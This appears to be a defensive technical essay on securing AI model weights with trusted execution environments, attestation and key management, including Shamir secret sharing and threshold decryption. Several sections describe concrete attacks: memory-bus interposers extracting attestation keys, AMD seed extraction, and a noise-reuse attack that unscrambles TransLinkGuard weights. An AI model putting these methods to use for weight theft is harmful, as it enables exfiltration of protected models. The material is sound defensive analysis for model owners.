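Erasing the key leaves the decrypted weights in memory, so the program must also erase them, along with any temporary copies, from both the CPU's and the GPU's memory. Siddique cautions that a status change in OPAQUE's Python software does not prove that a production system has erased anything.

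## Attacks on the hardware that holds the decrypted weights

Attestation depends on keys that the model owner does not control. The chip maker gives each processor a secret and certifies the signing key derived from it. These keys form a second hierarchy, separate from the owner's, with the chip maker at the top. An attacker who extracts the signing key from one chip may be able to obtain the data key from the owner's key service without first stealing any of the owner's keys.

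### The chip maker's key hierarchy

On Intel servers, the machine's own key is the Provisioning Certification Key. Intel issues a certificate for it, and Intel's software on the machine uses it to certify the keys that sign attestation reports.

AMD derives its chips' signing keys, much as a bank derives card keys. As Shen and Qin explain in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), each chip contains a secret 256-bit root seed, and a one-way hash function H turns the seed into a chain:

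S<sub>255</sub> = root seed, and S<sub>v−1</sub> = H(S<sub>v</sub>).

Firmware version v receives only a value computed from S<sub>v</sub>. The chip hashes the seed 55 times for version 200 and 54 times for version 201. An attacker who breaks version 200 can compute the keys of older versions but not the key of version 201, as in the reversed chain that Banksys used for Proton. When AMD fixes a flaw, it raises the version number, and a key service can then reject reports signed with an older version's key.

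The manufacturer could forge reports too. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) says that the manufacturer knows each chip's signing key or the secret from which that key is derived. A thief inside the company, or a government with the power to demand those secrets, could therefore imitate any of its chips. The model owner cannot replace this root or divide it among several people, and can only choose whose chips to trust.

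### What one extracted key can do

Suppose an attacker buys a server of an approved type and extracts its signing key at home. The attacker can then use that key to sign a report that lists the approved software's measurements, the key service's fresh nonce and the attacker's own public key. The manufacturer's certificate for the signing key is genuine, so the verifier cannot tell this report from a real one. The service then encrypts the data key under the attacker's public key and sends it.

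The attacker also needs the encrypted weights, the wrapped data key and a login the service accepts. A dishonest customer has all of these. An outsider would have to steal them, but the design keeps the first two in less protected storage.

In the graph of the key hierarchy, a policy that accepts any genuine chip adds an edge to the data key from every such chip in the world. An owner could guard all 1,000 endpoints perfectly and still lose the weights to a machine outside that set. HID's iClass had a similar weakness, because anyone could buy a reader and extract the master key from it. In the leak formula, this risk belongs beside p<sub>root</sub>, because one extraction is enough to leak the weights, however few endpoints the owner runs.

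### Physical attacks on memory

A processor encrypts a TEE's data before sending it to the server's memory modules. In 2025 and 2026, researchers defeated this protection with interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and its slot.

Most of these attacks work because the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext until the encryption key changes. Programs often write predictable values to memory, so an attacker can use a dictionary to match ciphertexts to their contents, as in the attack on IBM's 4758. Intel's earlier TEE for PCs varied the encryption with every write. Intel gave that up for servers to protect up to a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes.

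The main attacks were:

- Battering RAM (2025) gave attackers read and write access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The device costs less than €50, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works.
- WireTap (September 2025) extracted a signing key from Intel's SGX on DDR4 servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, puts the equipment at under $1,000 and the time at under 45 minutes.
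- TEE.fail (October 2025) extended this to servers with the newer DDR5 memory, again for under $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine with the highest trust status. On AMD's newest generation they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine.
- DDRop (September 2026) makes the processor read old data as if it were new. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, used it to interfere with protected virtual machines on Intel and AMD servers and to forge Intel attestation reports. Their device runs at the memory's normal speed, so it is harder to notice than earlier ones, and takes minutes to install.

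All four attacks require someone to open the server. Earlier work estimated that the setup would cost about $170,000, which limited such attacks to well-funded laboratories. The new results make them feasible for hobbyists.

In one demonstration, Chuang and colleagues presented NVIDIA's attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU programs without TEE protection. An endpoint that did this would receive the data key and decrypt the weights where they could be copied. A nonce does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can forward it to the other computer.

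The other target was Secret, a blockchain network in which every node's TEE holds the same master key. The researchers extracted one node's private key from its protected memory and used it to obtain the master key. A model owner who gives 1,000 endpoints the same data key takes the same risk, because compromising one endpoint can expose the key for all of them.

The interposers attach to the CPU's memory, but they still threaten a running model's weights, which are mostly in the GPU's memory. In NVIDIA's design, the data key arrives in the CPU's confidential virtual machine, and a thief with a copy of the ciphertext needs only that 32-byte key to decrypt it. *CloakLM* also describes a device that snoops on the connection between CPU and GPU, but encrypting that traffic, as NVIDIA's protected mode does, counters it.

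### How the manufacturers replied

Intel and AMD both consider these attacks outside the scope of their TEEs. Intel (2025) declined to register WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities because its memory encryption offers only limited confidentiality against someone with physical access. Intel pointed to an optional integrity check on recent processors that helps against Battering RAM. This check would probably not stop DDRop, since old data was valid when the processor wrote it. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintained the company's position for DDR5 servers, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said there would be no fixes.

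AMD has released fixes for at least one physical attack despite calling it out of scope. The attack, which AMD disclosed in August 2026, could let someone run their own code on the chip's security processor. By then, AMD had already released firmware fixes for several generations of its server processors (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, 2026). Firmware cannot repair the memory encryption itself, however. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption in its existing processors, so the weakness will remain for as long as those servers are in use.

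The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a public cloud, where the operator guards the building and the customer mainly fears other software. It is a serious problem for a model in a customer's own data center, because the customer may be the attacker and has physical access to the hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list protection against physical attacks among the assurances that RAND's SL4 and SL5 require of a TEE, but the manufacturers say their processors do not provide it.

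### Attacks that need only software

Other attacks require control of the server's software but no physical access. AMD's threat model includes them, and an intruder who has taken over the operator's machines from another country could carry them out.

Two attacks, Fabricked and *Mior* (2026), use different methods to interfere with how AMD's processors route memory traffic, which keeps the protections for virtual machines from starting properly. A malicious host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. Fabricked worked every time in the researchers' tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. *SKYFALL*, which its researchers will present in 2027, recovers data from protected virtual machines through traces left in the processor's cache. AMD has registered it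 as a vulnerability.

Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD server processors with the current TEE. Milan did not properly protect the fuses that store the seed. An attacker with the seed can start at the top of the hash chain and compute the signing key for every firmware version, including versions that AMD has not yet released, so the chain gives no protection.

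AMD replied that no action was necessary, since the attack depends on an older flaw. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) states that firmware has blocked that flaw since 2021. But an attacker who controls the machine can reinstall firmware from before the fix, extract the seed and forge a report that appears to come from the latest version. The versioned keys were meant to stop this, so AMD's answer is unconvincing. An owner of valuable weights should not release them to Milan processors.

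### Scrambled weights and reused noise

Some designs try to avoid needing a protected GPU. The owner scrambles the weights in advance, an ordinary GPU computes with the scrambled weights, and a small TEE keeps only the secret needed to get correct results. Someone who copies the GPU's memory should get a useless model.

*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) shows how to break TransLinkGuard, a design of this kind, without attacking the TEE. The owner shuffles the rows of a weight matrix W into a secret order. The TEE must shuffle the model's intermediate values, a, into the same order before the GPU multiplies them by the matrix. An attacker could otherwise work out the order by comparing the values before and after shuffling, so the TEE first adds random noise, m. The GPU returns (a + m)W, and the TEE subtracts mW to get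 aW.

With new random noise every time, the values sent to the GPU reveal nothing. But to calculate mW, the TEE would have to multiply the noise by the whole matrix, which is the work it wanted to hand to the GPU. Practical versions therefore prepare a small number K of noise vectors at startup, store their products with W, and mix them in new proportions each time:

m = α<sub>1</sub>m<sub>1</sub> + … + α<sub>K</sub>m<sub>K</sub>.

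The proportions are new, but the ingredients are always the same. Suppose there is only one stored vector, (1, 2, 3), and ignore the shuffling for a moment. The TEE sends

(a<sub>1</sub> + α, a<sub>2</sub> + 2α, a<sub>3</sub> + 3α).

An attacker who runs the same input twice can subtract one result from the other and learn that the noise always has the proportions 1 : 2 : 3. Twice the first number minus the second equals 2a<sub>1</sub> − a<sub>2</sub> for any α, so the noise cancels. Storing more vectors only forces the attacker to observe more runs, because a real model's values have thousands of dimensions and the noise covers just K of them. Once the noise is gone, the attacker can recover the secret order and unscramble the weights.

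The attack took about six minutes for one layer of Llama-3-8B, so all 32 layers would take a little over three hours at that rate. It also works on models with 405 billion parameters. The mistake resembles repeating a nonce in AES-GCM, and better hardware would not correct it. Despite the physical attacks, a fully protected GPU is the better choice for a valuable model because NVIDIA's protected mode reduces speed by only a few percent.

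### Which defenses lower the risk

| Defense | Against a key extracted from an outside machine | Against an attack on an approved endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing keys only to named chips | Blocks the request | No effect |
| Guarding the site | No effect | Makes physical attacks less likely |
| Limiting outgoing data | No effect | Slows theft of the weights over the network, but not of the key |
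| Revoking a chip | Blocks later requests | Blocks later requests |

In Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organization reads the unique identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The verifier checks the attestation as usual and then compares the identifier in the evidence with the one in the certificate. An attacker who has extracted a key from another machine fails this check, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to that machine's identifier. The check adds about five milliseconds and works on Intel, AMD and Arm processors.

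Naming chips also helps against a weakness in encrypted connections that rely on attestation. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that an attacker can silently redirect such a connection to a compromised machine, because attestation identifies software, not a location. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented such attacks.

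The Ritual engineer's survey found that Microsoft's and Amazon's attestations identify the operator, but that Google's standard ones for Intel and AMD processors did not. Anyone could run Google's published firmware on their own hardware and produce evidence that looked the same. Intel's scheme lets machine owners sign their machines' identifiers, but it covers only Intel processors. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) relies on an additional security chip, which takes 300 to 550 milliseconds to respond. That delay hardly matters for a key that an endpoint requests at startup, so the choice of scheme should depend on how far each can be trusted and which hardware it covers.

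A certificate is only as trustworthy as the organization that signs it, so if the customer runs the data center, the customer's own signature gives the model owner little assurance. The owner could instead record the identifiers before delivery, but the named chips would still end up in the customer's building. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers with physical access to the named machines.

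Guarding the site directly lowers p<sub>endpoint</sub>. TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, according to the survey, so even a short unsupervised visit is dangerous. Large cloud data centers have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance, which make such a visit difficult, but an owner's weakest sites determine its overall risk. Suppose 950 endpoints in guarded buildings each have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of leaking the weights in a year, and 50 in ordinary server rooms each have a 1 in 1,000 chance. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 5%. Without those 50 endpoints, it falls below 0.1%. Guards do nothing against attacks like Mior, for which prompt firmware updates are the main defense.

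Limits on outgoing data lower p<sub>endpoint</sub> only for remote theft of the decrypted weights. They cannot stop an attacker from sending out the data key, which is small enough to fit within the limits, or an operator from leaving with a disk.

Revoking a chip whose key has been stolen protects only the data keys that the thief has not yet received. Someone also has to discover the theft, which is unlikely if the attacker extracted the key from a privately owned server. With TEE Anchor, an organization can withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the manufacturer to act. For a Milan processor whose root seed has leaked, revocation must be permanent, because no firmware update can give the chip a new seed.

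## Holding, splitting and replacing the weight-release key

A model owner cannot repair the chip makers' keys, but it can decide how to keep its own. The weight-release key can fail in three ways: a thief copies it, someone without the key gets the key service to use it for them, or the owner loses it. Protecting against one failure often makes another more likely. For example, keeping a second copy in another safe guards against loss but gives thieves another copy to steal.

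*Deploying AI Systems Securely*, guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends encrypting the weights and storing the keys in an HSM. This makes theft difficult but does little against misuse, because an HSM decrypts for anyone its policy allows. The owner also needs a backup in case the device fails.

### Where to keep the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations.

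| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's own key service, in the model owner's account | Convenient, and may come with built-in support for attestation | Anyone who takes over the account or the provider can decrypt the weights |
| A machine that belongs to the model owner | Keeps the key away from the company that hosts the model | The owner must build the service, check attestation correctly and secure an outside connection |
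| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves protected hardware | The owner must build the service, and some TEEs have no permanent storage |

The cloud provider's own service is vulnerable to the policy edit described earlier, in which an intruder takes over the administrator's account and gives their own login permission to decrypt. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because the intruder can write the new rule without requiring it.

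The right to edit the policy is therefore as powerful as the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list several ways to obtain that right, including phishing, a compromised workstation, a leaked access token and a recruited employee. An intruder could also add a malicious program's measurement to the approved list. That may be harder to notice than a new login, because it looks like a routine software update.

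Requiring two people to approve every edit makes it much harder for an intruder to change the policy. Suppose ten administrators each have a 1% chance of losing control of their account in a given year. If any one of them can edit the policy, the chance that an intruder can do so is 9.6%. If an edit needs two of them, the chance falls to 0.4%, provided the break-ins are independent and nobody approves a colleague's request without reading it. From SL3, RAND requires two approvals for changes to security-relevant code, with no way to force a change through. At SL4 it adds a delay of, for example, 24 hours before changes to the code that gives access to the weights take effect, so that others can object. The same rules should apply to changes to a release policy.

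Once the service moves to the owner's machine, an intruder in the cloud account can no longer change the policy from there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the move eliminates the risk of policy edits by an attacker, but this overstates the benefit, since the owner's machine has administrators too. Whether the move makes the key safer depends on the owner's engineers, because a small company that writes its own attestation checks could easily make a worse mistake than a large cloud provider would.

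If the TEE has no permanent storage, a key service inside it must keep its key in encrypted memory and run continuously, so a power failure would destroy the key.

Emergency access can undermine any of these arrangements. Experts told RAND that some organizations give certain staff, for example in operations or legal departments, "break glass" access to all encryption keys. Some of those departments know little about security, which makes them easier to attack.

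### Keeping the service offline

For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when an endpoint needs to decrypt the weights. A stolen password is then useless most of the time, and staff can watch each connection.

This suits a research model with a few endpoints. If five endpoints each restart once a month, staff have to connect the service about once a week. With 1,000 endpoints, one would restart every 43 minutes on average, so the service would be online almost constantly. Connecting it automatically would save work, but an attacker might be able to trigger the connection too.

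A large deployment can still keep its root key offline and give the online service only the current version's keys, but that version remains exposed.

Keeping the service offline also does not undo an edit that an intruder has already made to its policy. The altered policy takes effect at the next connection, so staff should compare it with a signed copy kept elsewhere before reconnecting the service.

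### What RAND and the SL5 standard require

RAND's requirements for keys become much stricter at the higher levels. At SL3, machines that store encryption keys must not run less secure applications. At SL4, a TEE must generate the key for the weights and be the only place that stores it, and the TEE's code must be unable to output it.

One of RAND's two options for storing weights at SL5 is a device like an HSM that holds both the weights and the key and allows only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND compares it with the devices that protect the root keys behind website certificates, but in 2024 knew of no existing version for AI. RAND also asks for an enclosure at "Security Level 6" of the US standard FIPS 140-3, which has only four levels. SL5 bans every alternative way to recover a key, so an owner who loses the key permanently loses the data it protects.

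A more detailed standard is in preparation. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published a first draft for a nonprofit task force that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its main rules for keys and encrypted weights are:

- Two people must authorize sensitive operations, especially those that involve protected models or their keys. For operations on weights, at least one of them must have the highest internal clearance. The system should enforce this technically, for example by splitting a key between them.
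- AI chips must store their keys in a dedicated secure component that the host computer cannot access.
- Machines with direct access to the weights must be in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility. Enclaves may not have direct network connections to each other, so large transfers between them must travel on encrypted physical media.

The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. It has no entry for SC-12, the US government's security control for establishing and managing keys, so it has no rules for backing up a release key or replacing a stolen one. NIST's standards for key management systems also have shortcomings, according to Bitar (2025). *Challenges with handling keys for secure AI* proposes a hierarchical system, although for models that run under homomorphic encryption.

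### One TEE and 1,000 endpoints

RAND's SL4 rule is simple to apply on one machine, but with 1,000 endpoints, a key that stays in one TEE cannot decrypt the weights in the other 999.

If every endpoint's TEE generates its own key, each endpoint needs its own ciphertext of the weights. The weights must also reach the TEE before it can encrypt them, so they have to travel under another key that both the sender and the receiver know. The encrypted disks that Thiergart and colleagues require between enclaves also need such a shared key. A transfer key can be short-lived, but a thief who obtains both it and a copy of the transfer can decrypt the weights.

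An owner could also read the rule more loosely and let the key move from one TEE to another after attestation, as long as it never appears outside a TEE. This is practical and lets all 1,000 endpoints share a ciphertext, but it puts the key in 1,000 places. RAND similarly left open whether and how one of its SL5 devices should be able to copy the weights to another.

As a compromise, one TEE at each customer's site could generate a key for the 20 endpoints there to share. The owner would then send 50 terabytes instead of a petabyte, and sending them would take a little over an hour at 100 gigabits per second.

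Even with these measures, the endpoints still hold readable weights. An owner who wants SL5 protection should probably not have 1,000 endpoints at 50 companies. Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard mainly for developers that use their most capable models internally to automate AI research, and they allow no connection between the internal network and the outside world.

### Splitting a key among five people

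Secret sharing divides a key into pieces, called shares, so that a chosen number of them can restore it. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) gives a method in which any smaller number of shares reveals nothing about the key.

The method works because two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and so on. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the owner hides the key in a parabola and gives each of five people one point on it. The following example uses the key 42 and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 101. A real scheme uses numbers of about 256 bits.

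1. The owner chooses two random numbers, here 17 and 5, and forms f(x) = 42 + 17x + 5x<sup>2</sup>. The key is f(0).
2. The five shares are f(1) = 64, f(2) = 96, f(3) = 37, f(4) = 89 and f(5) = 50. For example, f(3) is 138, which leaves a remainder of 37.
3. The owner destroys the formula and any other copies of the key.
4. To restore the key, the first three people compute 3 × 64 − 3 × 96 + 37 = −59. Adding 101 gives 42.

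Any other three shares also give 42, with different multipliers. For the last three, 10 × 37 − 15 × 89 + 6 × 50 = −665, and adding 7 × 101 gives 42.

Two shares give a thief no information about the key. From f(1) and f(2), the thief can work out that the key equals f(3) − 96, but f(3) could be any number from 0 to 100. All 101 keys therefore remain equally likely, however much computing power the thief has.

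The table shows the benefit, assuming that each copy or share has a 1% chance of being stolen and a 1% chance of being lost each year, and that all these events are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of theft | Chance of loss |
|---|---|---|
| One complete key | 1% | 1% |
| Five complete copies | 4.9% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Five shares, all needed | 1 in 10 billion | 4.9% |
| Five shares, any three needed | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

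The 2025 online election of the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) showed the danger of requiring every share of a key. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could secretly decrypt votes. One trustee lost his part, and the association had to cancel the result, according to *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. As heise online's *WTF* observed, the cryptographers had evidently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The IACR will now require two of three keys (Slashdot's *Cryptographers Cancel Election Results After Losing Decryption Key* (2025)). Rerunning an election costs far less than retraining a frontier model.

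Shares also make coercion harder, because a criminal or government has to pressure three holders. It helps if the holders live in different countries and have different employers. However, three holders who refuse to cooperate can block a 3-of-5 scheme, so an attacker who wants to shut the model down could also target holders. At SL5, RAND recommends physical protection for people with access to sensitive materials, and this should include the holders of shares.

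### Where the key comes back together

Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* gives the example of a company whose signing device needs magnetic cards from any three executives, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a signature. But the device rebuilds the complete signing key each time and then destroys it. A device that has been tampered with can keep the key after three honest people use it once.

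The holders of a release key should therefore enter their shares directly into an HSM, not an ordinary computer. The HSM then has the whole key and may run for months. During that time, an intruder who edits its policy can misuse the key without any shares. Ordinary secret sharing protects the backup and can control startup, but it doesn't prevent misuse of a running service.

Threshold decryption avoids restoring the release key. Suppose the private release key is s, the public key is g<sup>s</sup>, and the owner has hidden the data key under a value that only someone who can compute u<sup>s</sup> can find. The number u is public and stored with the ciphertext. Three devices with the shares s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and s<sub>3</sub> each raise u to the power of their share. The endpoint combines the results with the same multipliers as before:

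u<sup>s</sup> = (u<sup>s<sub>1</sub></sup>)<sup>3</sup> · (u<sup>s<sub>2</sub></sup>)<sup>−3</sup> · u<sup>s<sub>3</sub></sup>.

The devices do this calculation in a mathematical group, such as an elliptic curve, where recovering a share from a result is infeasible. The complete s never exists during decryption. Combining the results does produce the data key, but if each device encrypts its result for the endpoint's TEE, the data key appears only inside that TEE, where the endpoint needs it.

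Each device must check the attestation and its own policy. Otherwise, an intruder who controls the program that forwards requests could get an answer from all five. Separate administrators are just as important, since one account that can edit all five policies would be a single point of failure.

| | One HSM | One HSM with a 3-of-5 backup | 3-of-5 threshold decryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief needs that HSM's key | The thief needs that HSM's key or three shares | The thief needs three shares |
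| Edited policy | One edit is enough | One edit is enough | The intruder needs three edits |
| Coercion | One administrator may be enough | One administrator may be enough | The attacker needs three people |
| Loss | One failure can be enough | The HSM and three shares must fail | Three shares must fail |

An elliptic-curve scheme would not withstand a large quantum computer. A simpler alternative is to split the data key itself into five shares, wrap each with AES, and store each in a different key service. The endpoint's TEE collects three of the shares over quantum-resistant connections and restores the data key. The owner has to create new shares for every data key, but five shares for each of 50 customers is only 250 per version.

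Splitting the release key does not protect the endpoints, which are probably the greater danger in most large deployments. An owner with weak endpoints should improve them first, although splitting the key is still worthwhile to guard against its loss.

### Four designs compared

The next table compares four ways to organize the keys for 50 customers with 20 endpoints each. In the two designs with customer keys, each customer also has its own random data key. The scores are judgments. "File" means an encrypted copy of the weights.

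| Event | One release key for all | Derived customer keys under one root | Independent root for each customer | Random endpoint keys made in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen ciphertext | Fair: a later leak at any of 1,000 endpoints opens it | Good: only 20 endpoints have its key | Good: only 20 endpoints have its key | Good: only one endpoint has its key |
| Leaked endpoint key | Poor: opens all 1,000 files | Fair: opens 20 files | Fair: opens 20 files | Fair: opens one file |
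| Leaked readable weights | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Edited policy | Poor: opens every file | Poor: one administrator may control all 50 policies | Poor: any of 50 policies is enough | Fair: can misdirect only new deliveries |
| Stolen root | Poor: opens every file | Poor: opens every file if the thief has the wrapped data keys | Poor: any of 50 roots is enough | Good: the endpoints have no common root |
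| Destroyed root | Poor: no endpoint can restart | Poor: no endpoint can restart | Fair: 20 endpoints cannot restart | Good: the other endpoints keep working |

Independent roots are a poor way to protect weights against theft, although they limit the damage one stolen root can do for bank cards. Every customer's file contains the same model, so each additional root gives a thief another chance to get it. If each root has a 0.1% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least one of 50 independent roots is 4.9%. Independent roots make sense mainly for customers who must be able to operate without the owner.

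Random endpoint keys score best but need the most data transfer. The owner must keep a master copy of the weights to supply new endpoints, and anyone who steals both that copy and its key has the model. That key can at least stay offline between deliveries.

For most commercial deployments, deriving customer keys from one root key is the best compromise, provided the owner splits the root key's backup and requires several independent approvals for each policy change. For a very valuable model at a few sites, a separate random key in each TEE is better.

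### After a root is stolen or lost

An owner who suspects that a thief has the root should act before the investigation is complete:

1. Stop releasing keys and preserve the key service's logs. Endpoints that are already running can continue until their leases expire.
2. Check every recent policy change and decryption, and find out whether the thief could also have copied wrapped data keys and ciphertext. If so, assume that the weights have leaked.
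3. Close the way in. This may mean replacing administrators' accounts, hardware and the people in charge. Postbank had to generate yet another key after problems with its first replacement.
4. Generate a new root on clean equipment, with witnesses, and give out new shares. Destroy the old shares once nothing depends on them.
5. Deliver new keys without relying on the old ones, for example through attested release.
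6. Re-encrypt the weights under new data keys if the thief may not have the ciphertext yet, and destroy the old files and their backups. Re-wrapping the old data keys is not enough.
7. Protect the next version only with the new keys, and do not release it to any endpoint that might still be under the thief's control.

RAND also recommends reporting severe breaches, or suspected ones, to law enforcement and others affected. An owner should do this early, because a leaked model may endanger people who have no contract with the company.

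If the root key is lost, any three holders in a 3-of-5 scheme can restore it. Otherwise, the owner can encrypt the weights again from an unencrypted copy, if one exists. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that owners of the riskiest models destroy the unencrypted weights once the encrypted version is ready, because a thief might find them. An owner who does this and then loses the key might have to train the model again.

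An owner who follows RAND's ban on key recovery can reduce the risk of losing the weights by storing a full copy in each of three separate enclaves, each with its own key. If each key has an independent 1% chance of loss, the chance of losing all three is one in a million, but thieves have three copies to attack.

Replacing the root key can't make stolen weights unreadable again. A thief who has saved the ciphertext and wrapped data keys can still decrypt them with the old root. The key service's logs can't show whether the thief has already decrypted the weights, because a thief with the root can do that on another computer.
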